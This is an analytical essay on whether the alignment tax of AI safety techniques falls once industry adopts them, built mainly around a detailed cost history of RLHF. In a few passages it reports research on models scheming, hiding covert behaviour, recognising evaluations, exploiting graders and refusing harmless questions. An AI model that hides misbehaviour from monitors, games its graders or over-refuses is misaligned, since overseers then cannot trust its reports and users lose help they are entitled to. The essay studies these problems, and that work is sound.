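# Does the cost of an AI safety technique fall once the industry adopts it?

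## The argument and how the cost of a safety technique is measured

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Developers can try to make a model safer at either stage, but doing so usually lowers its scores, takes extra computing or staff time, or delays its release. Researchers use "alignment tax" or "safety tax" to mean any extra cost of making an AI system safer or better aligned with its developers' intentions, compared with the same system without that work.

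The size of the tax matters most when a developer must decide whether to adopt a technique that nobody has used at full scale. Suppose a company is considering a training choice meant to make scheming less likely, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes as "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda". The company has only a cost estimate from small models.

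*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives one such estimate. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well under temptation. On questions offering an aligned and a misaligned action, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. After post-training, the average score on seven capability tests was two to four percentage points lower than without the added documents. The largest commercial models have orders of magnitude more parameters, and it is unclear whether their developers should expect a loss of four points, one or none.

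One argument is that early estimates of a safety technique's cost are too high, because engineers find ways to reduce the cost once the technique becomes standard. Whether this is right depends partly on what "cost" means.

### Three kinds of alignment tax

Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano. Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, he saw two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them or helping them coordinate, and the other is to reduce it. The claim that adoption lowers a technique's cost connects the two, because it implies that accepting the tax for a while will reduce it.

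The usual breakdown comes from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which Jan Leike wrote when he led alignment research at OpenAI. A performance tax is a loss of ability, where the aligned model scores lower on some task than the unaligned one. A development tax is what the developer spends on aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one fit to release.

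These costs change in different ways as a technique spreads. Leike pointed out that most of the development tax on RLHF did not depend on model size, so the same code and about the same effort would serve a model ten times larger. That kind of cost becomes a smaller share of the budget as budgets grow. Delay also falls once a team can reuse its data and tools, but Leike warned against assuming this would continue, since more capable models would at some point need different techniques.

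A recent case shows how one response can involve several kinds of cost. In August 2026 OpenAI was responding to a security incident and to signs that an upcoming model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release and a continuing hold on the largest planned run, both of which count as delay. The company also estimated that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it monitors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said that the figure reflected internal research and that customers would not pay for it, so it belongs with the development tax rather than with the running cost of each answer. If OpenAI applied the same monitoring to customers'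 traffic, it would be a cost of serving the product, and a competitor without it could charge less.

Which kind of safety tax matters most depends on how projects compete. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, similarly distinguished between performance, cost and date, and imagined a race in which the first project past some threshold takes everything. In that race, a system twice as capable at half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late.

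### Lost performance as extra computing

A two-point drop on a reasoning benchmark is hard to value or to compare with a week's delay. Leike proposed converting such drops into computation. If the aligned model needs T% more computation when answering to match the unaligned model's score, the tax is T%.

His example uses best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a scoring method picks the best. If the aligned model needs best-of-2 on every task, it does twice the work, so the tax is 100%. Leike then supposed that it needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, and gave the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%. The correct figure is 3 × 10% = 30%, because the model would have written one of the four answers anyway. If all tasks take about the same amount of computing, the total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original. The method that gave 40% would also make the tax for best-of-2 on every task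 200%, instead of 100%. If a share p of tasks needs n answers each, the tax is p × (n − 1).

The conversion works only if the developer can tell which tasks need the extra attempts, and if those attempts help. A model that has lost a piece of knowledge may not recover it in four tries, and a model that has learned to refuse some harmless question will probably keep refusing it. There may be no amount of computing that can make up for losses like these.

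Still, a percentage can be converted directly into a price, and Leike used this to explain why even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. He assumed that several companies have equally capable pretrained models. If only one of them incurs the tax, its customers get less for the same money, and API customers can easily switch. He cited OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 as an example. It launched with more conservative restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he noted that the products also differed in other ways.

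Later market data make the price side of this worry look smaller. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy answers from hundreds of models. Comparing companies that host the same model, they estimated a price elasticity just above one, so a host that charges 10% more loses a little over 10% of its volume and its revenue hardly changes. Openly released models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet most of the usage went to closed models. The open models' share rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December.

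The elasticity is a short-run figure, though, and Leike was worried about the long run. In the same data, buyers also moved quickly to newer models, and none of the ten most used models of December 2025 had existed in February. A developer might suffer little from charging 10% more and still suffer badly from releasing a model three months late, or one that is visibly worse at programming.

Much larger taxes may be tolerable for AI that doesn't have to compete in a market. Leike's example was AI that does alignment research inside a company. If the computing for that research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

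### The argument and the objection to it

The case for discounting an early cost estimate rests on three premises:

1. Researchers make the first measurement on a version of the technique that nobody has optimised.
2. Adoption brings engineering effort.
3. That effort lowers the cost and leaves the safety benefit intact.

The first premise is often true, and the pretraining experiment is a good example. Tice and colleagues suggest that their models lost points because the makers of DCLM, the dataset used as ordinary training text, had tuned it heavily on several of the same tests. Almost anything added to a carefully tuned mixture will make it worse at first. Tice and colleagues also could not afford to repeat the runs, so nobody knows how much of the two-to-four-point loss is due to chance.

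Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found a more general version of the problem. Researchers usually compare datasets by training small models on each with identical settings, to be fair, but each dataset has its own best settings. With a model of 125 million parameters, slightly increasing the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the model) reversed the ranking of two datasets. Similarly, a safety technique tested with settings chosen for the ordinary recipe may look more costly than it is, while settings that happen to suit the safety version would make its cost look too low. As a partial remedy, the paper found that small models trained with a very low learning rate gave nearly the same ranking of 23 datasets as larger, fully tuned models.

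Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the computing, but also cases where such predictions failed once the training recipe changed. Only an experiment on a larger model can settle which case applies. Small models also cannot show behaviours that appear only above a certain size. For scheming, this is a greater problem when measuring a technique's benefit than when measuring its cost. A 6.9-billion-parameter model can take a mathematics test, but Tice and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks the abilities needed for more advanced misbehaviour.

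The second premise rests mostly on incentives. A 1% cut in a technique's cost may pay for a team of engineers at a company that applies it in every training run or every answer, but it is worth little to a laboratory that tries the technique once. Similarly, in manufacturing, unit cost falls as cumulative output grows, a pattern called the learning curve.

The counterargument is that, even if all of this is true, the third premise is false because the safety benefit does not stay intact. Once a technique is part of a commercial product, engineers tune it for capability, computing bills and customer preferences, which they measure every day. Some of that tuning will lower the technique's cost by making it do less. If nobody measures the safety benefit as often as the cost, the company will notice that the cost has fallen but not that the benefit has too.

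Scheming is about the worst case for such measurement. OpenAI reported in 2025, from work with Apollo Research, that training its o3 model against covert behaviour cut the rate of that behaviour from 13% to 0.4% of tests. Such a drop can mean that the model has stopped scheming or that it has learned to hide it better, and the test results look the same either way. The trained models were also more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which by itself lowers the rate. *Why “training against scheming” is hard* (2025) argues that developers should do such training anyway, but lists ways it can fail, including training scenarios that are too narrow and a model that exploits flaws in the system grading it. An engineer who made this training cheaper could easily weaken it without changing any test score.

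### Why a measured cost falls

Even a well-documented fall in cost does not establish the argument, because several different things produce one.

The argument requires the cost to fall because the technique itself is better engineered. Tice and colleagues give a small example. When they added their documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training, they used about a tenth as much synthetic text, and the average benchmark score dropped by two points instead of four. After post-training, this model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the version that had the documents throughout. If single runs can be trusted, the change halved the average drop in scores and kept nearly all the safety benefit. The improvement was uneven, though, as the later version did better on common-sense reasoning but worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

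General progress in models and hardware also lowers costs, even if no one works on safety. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold each year. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a GPT-4-class model fell about a thousandfold in two years. At that rate, a safety step that once added $100 to a job would add ten cents without any improvement in the step itself. Its share of the bill would be the same, and rivals' prices would have fallen just as much. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, a 10% computing handicap from a safety technique amounts to two or three weeks of progress, and a 30% handicap to six to nine weeks. For anyone tracking a technique over time, general progress mainly makes it harder to tell how much the technique itself has improved. König and colleagues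 single out calendar time as a confounder, since newer models differ from older ones in design, training data and how closely that data resembles the tests, all at once.

The alignment tax may be lower for larger models for another reason. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) treats a model's internal state as a point in a d-dimensional space, and assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in that space. Safety training moves the state along the safety direction, which affects a capability only if the two directions are not at right angles. Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space that the capabilities span, which ranges from 0 to 1. For example, if there is a single capability, and the angle between its direction and the safety direction has a cosine of 0.3, then τ = 0.09. The developer can then get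 √(1 − 0.09), or about 95%, of the greatest possible safety gain without changing the capability.

The rate has two parts. The first comes from capabilities that share real structure with safety, and making the model larger does not remove it. The second arises because a finite model has to represent many unrelated features in a limited number of dimensions. For m′ unrelated capabilities in a model of width d, the second part is about m′/d, so a hundred such capabilities would contribute roughly 0.024 at a width of 4,096 and 0.006 at four times that width. This part does not shrink if m′ grows in proportion to d.

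This is a theory, and Young does not present the earlier experiments that fit it as evidence for it. Because the definition uses a squared quantity, it shows that safety and a capability overlap, but not whether they conflict or help each other. The theory suggests a useful test, which is to plot the tax on each task against model size and see which taxes level off.

The measured cost of a technique can also fall because the baseline has changed. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's score on a set of general tests minus its score after safety training. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, start from the finished model, remove its tendency to refuse, and measure how often a judge finds the modified version more helpful on questions that sound dangerous but are not. Both measures are reasonable, but they can give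 quite different results for the same model. On the second, two equally helpful models would score 50%, not zero, if the judge allowed no ties. The choice of baseline can even change the sign of the cost. Leike noted that raw pretrained models are so hard to use that RLHF had a negative alignment tax for most purposes, meaning that it improved performance. Once every developer uses a training method, that method becomes part of the baseline, and comparisons no longer capture its cost because nobody sells a model trained without it.

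Finally, the safety aim may have weakened. Yoon and colleagues tested four openly available models in English and five other languages. In some of the other languages, one model, Qwen3-32B, lost little helpfulness because its safety training was failing to engage, so it also gave little protection. Anyone who measured only the loss of helpfulness would have taken this for good engineering. Developers can also lower the aim on purpose. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line in OpenAI's revised safety framework that says "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

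### Which techniques developers adopt

Developers do not adopt techniques at random, which also complicates the choice of histories. Tice and colleagues remark that a safety technique is more likely to come into use if it costs little and fits existing training pipelines. If the techniques in wide use had a low cost from the start, their low cost today does not show whether adoption reduces cost.

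This doubt applies to RLHF, the usual example. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the leading laboratories adopted it because they needed it to compete, and probably not out of concern about catastrophic risk. Engineers will work on a technique that customers pay for, whatever it does for safety, but a technique that only makes scheming less likely has no such customers.

Selection can distort the record further. Developers tend to drop techniques whose cost stays high, so the later record mostly covers techniques whose cost was low or fell. But selection can also bias the record against the argument. Suppose ten techniques each cost three points, and small experiments misjudge each cost by a point or two in either direction. Developers will pick the techniques that seemed to cost one or two points. When better measurements later show that these cost three, their cost will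 appear to have risen with adoption.

No statistical correction is available with so few cases. What helps is to include techniques that developers tried and abandoned, and cases from outside AI in which a government required adoption whatever the cost. It also helps to look closely at dates, since a cost that fell before a technique became standard cannot have fallen because of it. For each history, then, there are five questions:

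1. What did the technique cost at first?
2. What did the cost become?
3. What lowered it?
4. Did adoption come before the fall?
5. What happened to the safety benefit?

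## How the cost of RLHF changed from 2017 to 2026

RLHF is the usual example of a technique that became cheap after the industry adopted it, and its record is long enough to track each kind of cost separately. In 2022, before most companies had adopted the method, researchers recovered most of the performance that models lost through RLHF. The price of a single judgement fell later, by a factor of at least 500 where an AI can replace the human judge, but total spending on post-training rose.

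### The procedure

The standard early recipe for RLHF comes from InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models. OpenAI made them by applying RLHF to GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020, and to two smaller models of the same design. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps.

In the first step, demonstration, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.

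Next come comparisons. For each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so someone who ranks nine answers supplies 36 comparisons after reading the prompt once. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y). If y₁ is the answer the contractor preferred and y₂ the other, training minimises

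−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the function that turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. A difference of 1 means that the reward model gives y₁ a 73% chance of being the preferred answer, and a difference of 2 means 88%.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts, the reward model grades the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This step needs no further human work. The quantity that PPO tries to maximise is the average of

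r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model, already trained on the demonstrations, gives it. The second term penalizes the model for drifting away from the starting model. The reward model was trained on answers much like the starting model's, and its scores are unreliable for other kinds of answers, so without the penalty the model would find answers that score well but that nobody likes. OpenAI set β to 0.02. If training makes an answer 1,000 times more likely, the penalty is 0.02 × log 1,000, or about 0.14, which is small compared with a reward difference of 1. Contractors gave poor ratings both to models trained without the penalty and to models trained with β set to 2.

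PPO is demanding to run because it uses four networks at once: the model in training, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model, and a "value function" that predicts the expected reward, so that the algorithm can tell whether an answer did better or worse than usual. OpenAI limited the computation from the beginning by using a reward model and a value function of only 6 billion parameters, even when training the 175-billion-parameter model.

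### What researchers expected before 2017

Christiano has recalled that, before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to, and many people working on alignment, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. They worried that a model would need far more judgements than anyone could pay for. The first RLHF project at OpenAI, in 2017, used Atari games and simulated robots, and he found it surprisingly successful. Five years later, rankings for 33,000 prompts were enough for a commercial language model. The sceptics had overestimated the cost, as one would expect from the argument for discounting early estimates.

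Christiano's own forecasts were wrong in the other direction. He planned to finish a version of RLHF for language models in the first half of 2018, and by the end of that year to have a prototype of a more ambitious scheme in which AI systems help people with the evaluation. Both schedules were too short by a factor of about 2.5. An early prototype, built in 2017 on an older type of language model, did not look promising enough to scale up. The team that completed the first language project in 2019 had to build a lot of infrastructure.

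People who doubted RLHF wrongly expected it to cost too much, and the person most committed to it underestimated how long it would take. Neither error is much evidence about how far to trust a measured cost. The doubts were general impressions, and Christiano described them years later while defending his decision to work on RLHF.

### Lost performance

OpenAI did measure how much RLHF lowered performance, and at first the drop was large. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter model on four standard tests, with a few worked examples in each prompt. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

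| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1 score) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU score) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column shows the effect of PPO-ptx, a fix in which Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective that rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text. Each update then trains the model both to give answers people like and to retain what it learned in pretraining. This recovered all of the lost performance on SQuAD and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation, and on HellaSwag the model scored higher than GPT-3. Contractors liked its answers about as much as before. Raising the drift penalty was simpler but did not work. In tests on the smallest model, even a β of 2, a hundred times the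 normal setting, recovered only part of the lost performance and reduced the reward.

The repair was incomplete. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the model with RLHF alone scored 13.1, and the repaired model scored only 15.2. A model trained only on the demonstrations scored 15.8, so most of that loss probably came from imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

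OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote in training, which doubled the training time. A ratio of 32 looked better in preliminary tests but would have taken several times as long. Adding the pretraining examples removed most of the performance tax but raised the development tax.

The repair also reversed some of RLHF's gain in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, RLHF alone raised the share of true answers from 31% to 55% in the smallest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Mixing in pretraining text lowered it to 30%. In the largest model, RLHF alone raised the share from 28% to 76%, and mixing in pretraining text lowered it to 71%, so nearly all of the gain remained. Testing the repair only on the small model would have suggested that it restored performance by undoing the training. The repair made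 little difference to the contractors' overall preferences at either size.

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic reported that RLHF did not lower the average test scores of its larger models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of many sizes up to 52 billion parameters and averaged their scores on seven tests. The small models scored worse after RLHF. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored better when the prompt contained no worked examples, and stayed level when it did. RLHF also made small models worse at programming and large ones better. The researchers call these gains "alignment bonuses", meaning a negative alignment tax, and warn that extrapolating from small models could lead to the wrong conclusion.

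Model size alone cannot explain why Anthropic found an alignment bonus where OpenAI had found an alignment tax, since OpenAI's model was more than three times as large. On HellaSwag, which both companies used, RLHF without pretraining text lowered OpenAI's score and raised Anthropic's. Anthropic also trained its models differently, skipping the human demonstrations, using much larger reward models, and collecting comparisons about harmlessness as well as helpfulness. OpenAI's worst losses were on translation and on the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Anthropic's seven tests included none of these, so its average could not have shown those losses.

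Bai and colleagues gave further reasons for caution. The people who supplied the feedback had been talking to 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited large models better than small ones. The format of the multiple-choice questions also favoured large models. The gains were modest, and on programming, adding a few examples to the prompt improved the original model slightly more than RLHF did.

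*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested how giving harmlessness more weight in training a reward model affects the model's ability to judge helpfulness. When harmlessness counted ten times as much, accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Larger models were better at learning both aims at once, so a developer would see this cost fall as its models grew, without doing any work on the technique.

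RLHF still reduced small models' other abilities after ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had made the technique famous. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied an openly available model of 3 billion parameters, using Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. As training raised the reward, scores in translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores in common sense first improved and then declined. The researchers tried several remedies, including stopping early, penalising changes to the model's weights, and restricting which changes training could make. Each reduced the declines but also lowered the reward.

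The best exchange rate came from a very simple method. Lin and colleagues took the model from before RLHF and the model from after it, and averaged their weights:

θ_new = (1 − α) × θ_before + α × θ_after, with α between 0 and 1.

Averaging the two models takes almost no computing, because it happens after training and a developer can try many values of α on the same pair. It also did better on two of three benchmarks than replaying pretraining text, even when there was four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. Averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the test scores, possibly because low-level knowledge about words is useful for all tasks. A refined version that uses different values of α for different layers slightly improved Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on every measure. Its reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, and its win rate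 against a version of GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. Lin and colleagues write that the tax "has not been fully eliminated".

The order of events fits poorly with the claim that adoption lowers cost. OpenAI reported RLHF's performance loss and a way to repair it in the same paper, eight months before ChatGPT, and Anthropic's result followed within weeks. Both companies had a commercial reason to solve the problem, since Ouyang and colleagues noted that a technique with a high alignment tax might never be adopted. But the improvement came from the teams developing RLHF, and it helped bring about adoption rather than resulting from it. A cheaper way to make the repair came after adoption.

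### Computing, staff and time

RLHF took little compute from the start. Ouyang and colleagues measured it in petaflop/s-days, one of which is a quadrillion operations per second kept up for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest InstructGPT, training on the demonstrations took 4.9 and reinforcement learning with the pretraining mix took 60, which together is about 1.8% of the compute used for pretraining. Contractors preferred even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size.

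In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike gave what he called a rough guess that InstructGPT had cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. His figure includes the code, the researchers' time, the contractors and the computing for experiments. If it is about right, the final training runs were a small part of the expense, and RLHF cost several times more than the computing alone would suggest. The same may be true of any safety technique whose published cost is a percentage of training compute.

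The delay from using RLHF fell quickly. According to Leike, the whole process, from collecting prompts to the final human evaluations, took about nine months for GPT-3. By late 2022 OpenAI could produce "a pretty good model" within three months, because it could reuse much of its data and code. The saving came from one company repeating its own work when few others had a comparable system, so it did not depend on RLHF becoming an industry standard. A company that adopts a safety technique alone might expect a similar saving by its second or third model.

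### Cheaper judgements and simpler training

Of all the costs of RLHF, the price of a judgement has fallen the most. A human preference costs about $5 to $20, while one from an AI model costs less than one cent. These figures come from *The state of post-training in 2025*, published in Interconnects, the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI.

Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, used about 1.4 million preference pairs. By Lambert's figures, collecting them from people at $5 to $20 each would have cost roughly $7 million to $28 million, while the same number of AI judgements would have cost less than $14,000. Companies can't save all of that in practice. Lambert claims that AI can replace people at most stages with "good enough" results, but he notes that the leading companies still buy human data for parts of both training and evaluation.

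AI feedback replaces the human judge in the second step with a model and changes nothing else in the procedure. In Lambert's experience, this became workable only with models of about GPT-4's ability. It then kept getting cheaper as the cost of running models fell. The biggest saving in the history of RLHF therefore came mostly from general progress in AI. Adoption probably helped by giving many people a reason to try AI judges, but engineering work on RLHF could not have produced a good enough judge in 2020.

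Two other changes simplified the training itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any given reward, the model that best satisfies the objective with the drift penalty has a known form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

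r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. This means that a developer can put the formula straight into the loss for the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly:

−log σ(β log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))).

DPO uses only two of the four networks that PPO needs, the model being trained and a frozen copy, and the model no longer has to generate answers during training. DPO still requires comparisons between answers, and the model learns only from answers that already exist.

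Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes a smaller cut. It keeps reinforcement learning but removes the value function, a network that in many set-ups is as large as the model itself. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes the first two more likely and the others less likely. The drawback is that the model must write several answers to every prompt, and all of them must be graded. For mathematics and programming, a program can check the answers, which removes the reward model as well.

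All three changes came into wide use after ChatGPT, so in this case adoption came before the fall in cost. Much of the demand came from people with little money who wanted to do what the large companies were doing. Lambert estimates that his institute's post-training project, Tülu 3, cost more than $1 million even without buying human data. He also points out that academics benefit greatly from the falling cost of running models.

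DPO was the cheapest method, but developers who could afford a more expensive one came to choose that instead. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* (2026), Lambert and Timbers, a colleague from the institute, review the published recipes of the leading open models. Meta trained Llama 3 without PPO, but needed six rounds, each using a reward model to pick the best of several answers before DPO began. After DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning central to post-training in January 2025, DPO disappeared from nearly all the leading recipes. Lambert suspects that DPO was most useful for smoothing out flaws in cruder pipelines. Timbers suspects that fashion played a part, since NVIDIA's team reported large gains from a traditional RLHF stage in one of its 2026 models.

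### Why the bill rose

Lambert estimates that the total cost of post-training rose even as unit prices fell. He puts it at far below $1 million for Meta's first Llama model, in early 2023, because that model had instruction tuning and no RLHF. His estimate is $10–20 million for Llama 2, a few months later, and more than $50 million for Llama 3.1, in 2024, though he says the Llama 3.1 figure could be much higher. These are an outsider's guesses, based mainly on staff numbers and data costs.

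The last increase in cost came from larger models and a post-training team of about 200 people, not from buying more preference data. Llama 3.1 used a similar amount of that data to Llama 2. Leike had expected something like this, noting that a company with more at stake in a larger model has reason to put a larger team on it.

By 2026 reinforcement learning had also become a large part of the computing used to develop a model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU hours in one full pipeline, or 17% of all computing apart from the offline generation of training data. For InstructGPT, the share was under 2%. Lambert estimates that post-training can take 40% or more of the total for models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1. Reinforcement learning's share may still be rising. In experiments with small models,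 *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the computing budget, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for a 680-million-parameter model.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) puts the cost of reinforcement learning at $2.6 million for the larger of two models. Writing the answers accounted for 43.8% of that and updating the model for 43.5%. The remaining 12.7%, or about $330,000, went to grading, which may cost very little per grade but had to be done a great many times.

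Companies still pay for human judgement, and the kind they now buy is more expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters are advertising $400 an hour to attorneys who will teach and grade models. In China, 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes a shift from labelling towards whole tasks, simulated workplaces and programs that check results. People in the industry told its reporters that one record of a user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440), and a complete record of an office task for about 10,000 yuan.

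Total spending is correspondingly large. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for this work, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports the figure from a financial document obtained by The Information. About 91% of the money came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

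The price per judgement can fall while the total bill rises. Suppose a developer once bought a million human comparisons at $10 each, for $10 million. A few years later it buys 100 million AI judgements at half a cent each, for $500,000, and 100,000 hours of expert work at $150 an hour, for $15 million. Counting each hour as one item, the average price has fallen from $10 to about 15 cents, but the bill has risen by more than half. The developer buys more judgements because they are cheap, and it spends more than it saves on expert work for questions the AI cannot answer.

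The argument depends on the cost of reaching a fixed result, which neither number measures. That cost has almost certainly fallen a great deal, because judgements and computing have become cheaper and a developer who wanted only what InstructGPT offered in 2022 could get it for much less today. The total bill is consistent with this, since it now covers a different product. Much of it is also not an alignment tax, because it improves the model's capabilities. The reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo model, for example, raised its score on a software engineering test from 58.4 to 72.6.

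A company deciding whether to adopt a safety technique may still care how much it will spend. If rivals keep raising the standard that the technique has to meet, the company will not benefit from the old standard becoming cheaper to meet.

### When the same technique stops working

Leike warned that more capable models would need different techniques, which is a reason not to extrapolate from OpenAI's faster pipeline. He was referring to tasks so hard that people struggle to evaluate the results. Developers would need AI systems to help human judges with those tasks, and the infrastructure to do this well did not yet exist in 2022.

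Lambert observes that in four years developers have moved on from nearly every part of InstructGPT's original recipe. They did so mostly to make models more capable. They now use few human demonstrations, AI systems probably supply a large share of the preferences, and reinforcement learning no longer mainly targets a reward model trained on human comparisons. In several leading recipes of 2026, developers instead train a set of specialist models, more than ten for DeepSeek's V4, and then train one general model to match whichever specialist is relevant to the task.

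Part of the reason is a trade-off much like the one OpenAI met in 2022. When developers train a single model on mathematics, programming and longer tasks with tools in one run, improving it in one area eventually makes it worse in another. Training specialists separately avoids some of this, but NVIDIA's team found that it could not simply combine specialists from substantially different training pipelines, and the final model often performed worse than a specialist in that specialist's field.

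The history of RLHF is therefore a limited guide to the cost of a new technique. OpenAI's early figures were a fair guide to the cost of the next model or two, and if anything were too high. Nobody could have used them to predict the cost of post-training in 2026, because by then developers were running a different procedure. Leike's hardest case has no price to track yet, because paying a lawyer $400 an hour helps only as long as the lawyer can tell which answer is better.

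## What developers optimised RLHF for after adopting it

Most of the engineering that followed RLHF's adoption went into making models more capable and more popular. According to the counterargument, this kind of effort will reduce a technique's safety benefit, or at least leave nobody measuring it. RLHF is the strongest example for that argument because companies had so much to gain from the technique. The evidence partly supports it. Commercial tuning damaged one of RLHF's benefits in 2025, though the developer reversed this within days. But RLHF's most serious weakness was present from the start.

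### The dispute over RLHF and ChatGPT

In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's success, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. Some people who were worried about AI risk had argued that RLHF made AI more profitable and so hastened the development of dangerous systems. Christiano thought RLHF did not yet matter much to revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought companies would have developed RLHF anyway by the time it did matter.

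Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, found this very hard to believe. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited most of that to RLHF. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive things, and he thought RLHF gave developers the control they needed to sell a chatbot.

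Christiano answered by comparing text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to imitate highly rated answers, with its successor, text-davinci-003, which used full RLHF. The side-by-side tests he had seen showed a real but modest difference. He attributed ChatGPT's success instead to its training for conversation, to how easily anyone could try it, and to the public not having noticed how much language models had improved since 2020. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data, so the difference between them may not be due to RLHF alone.

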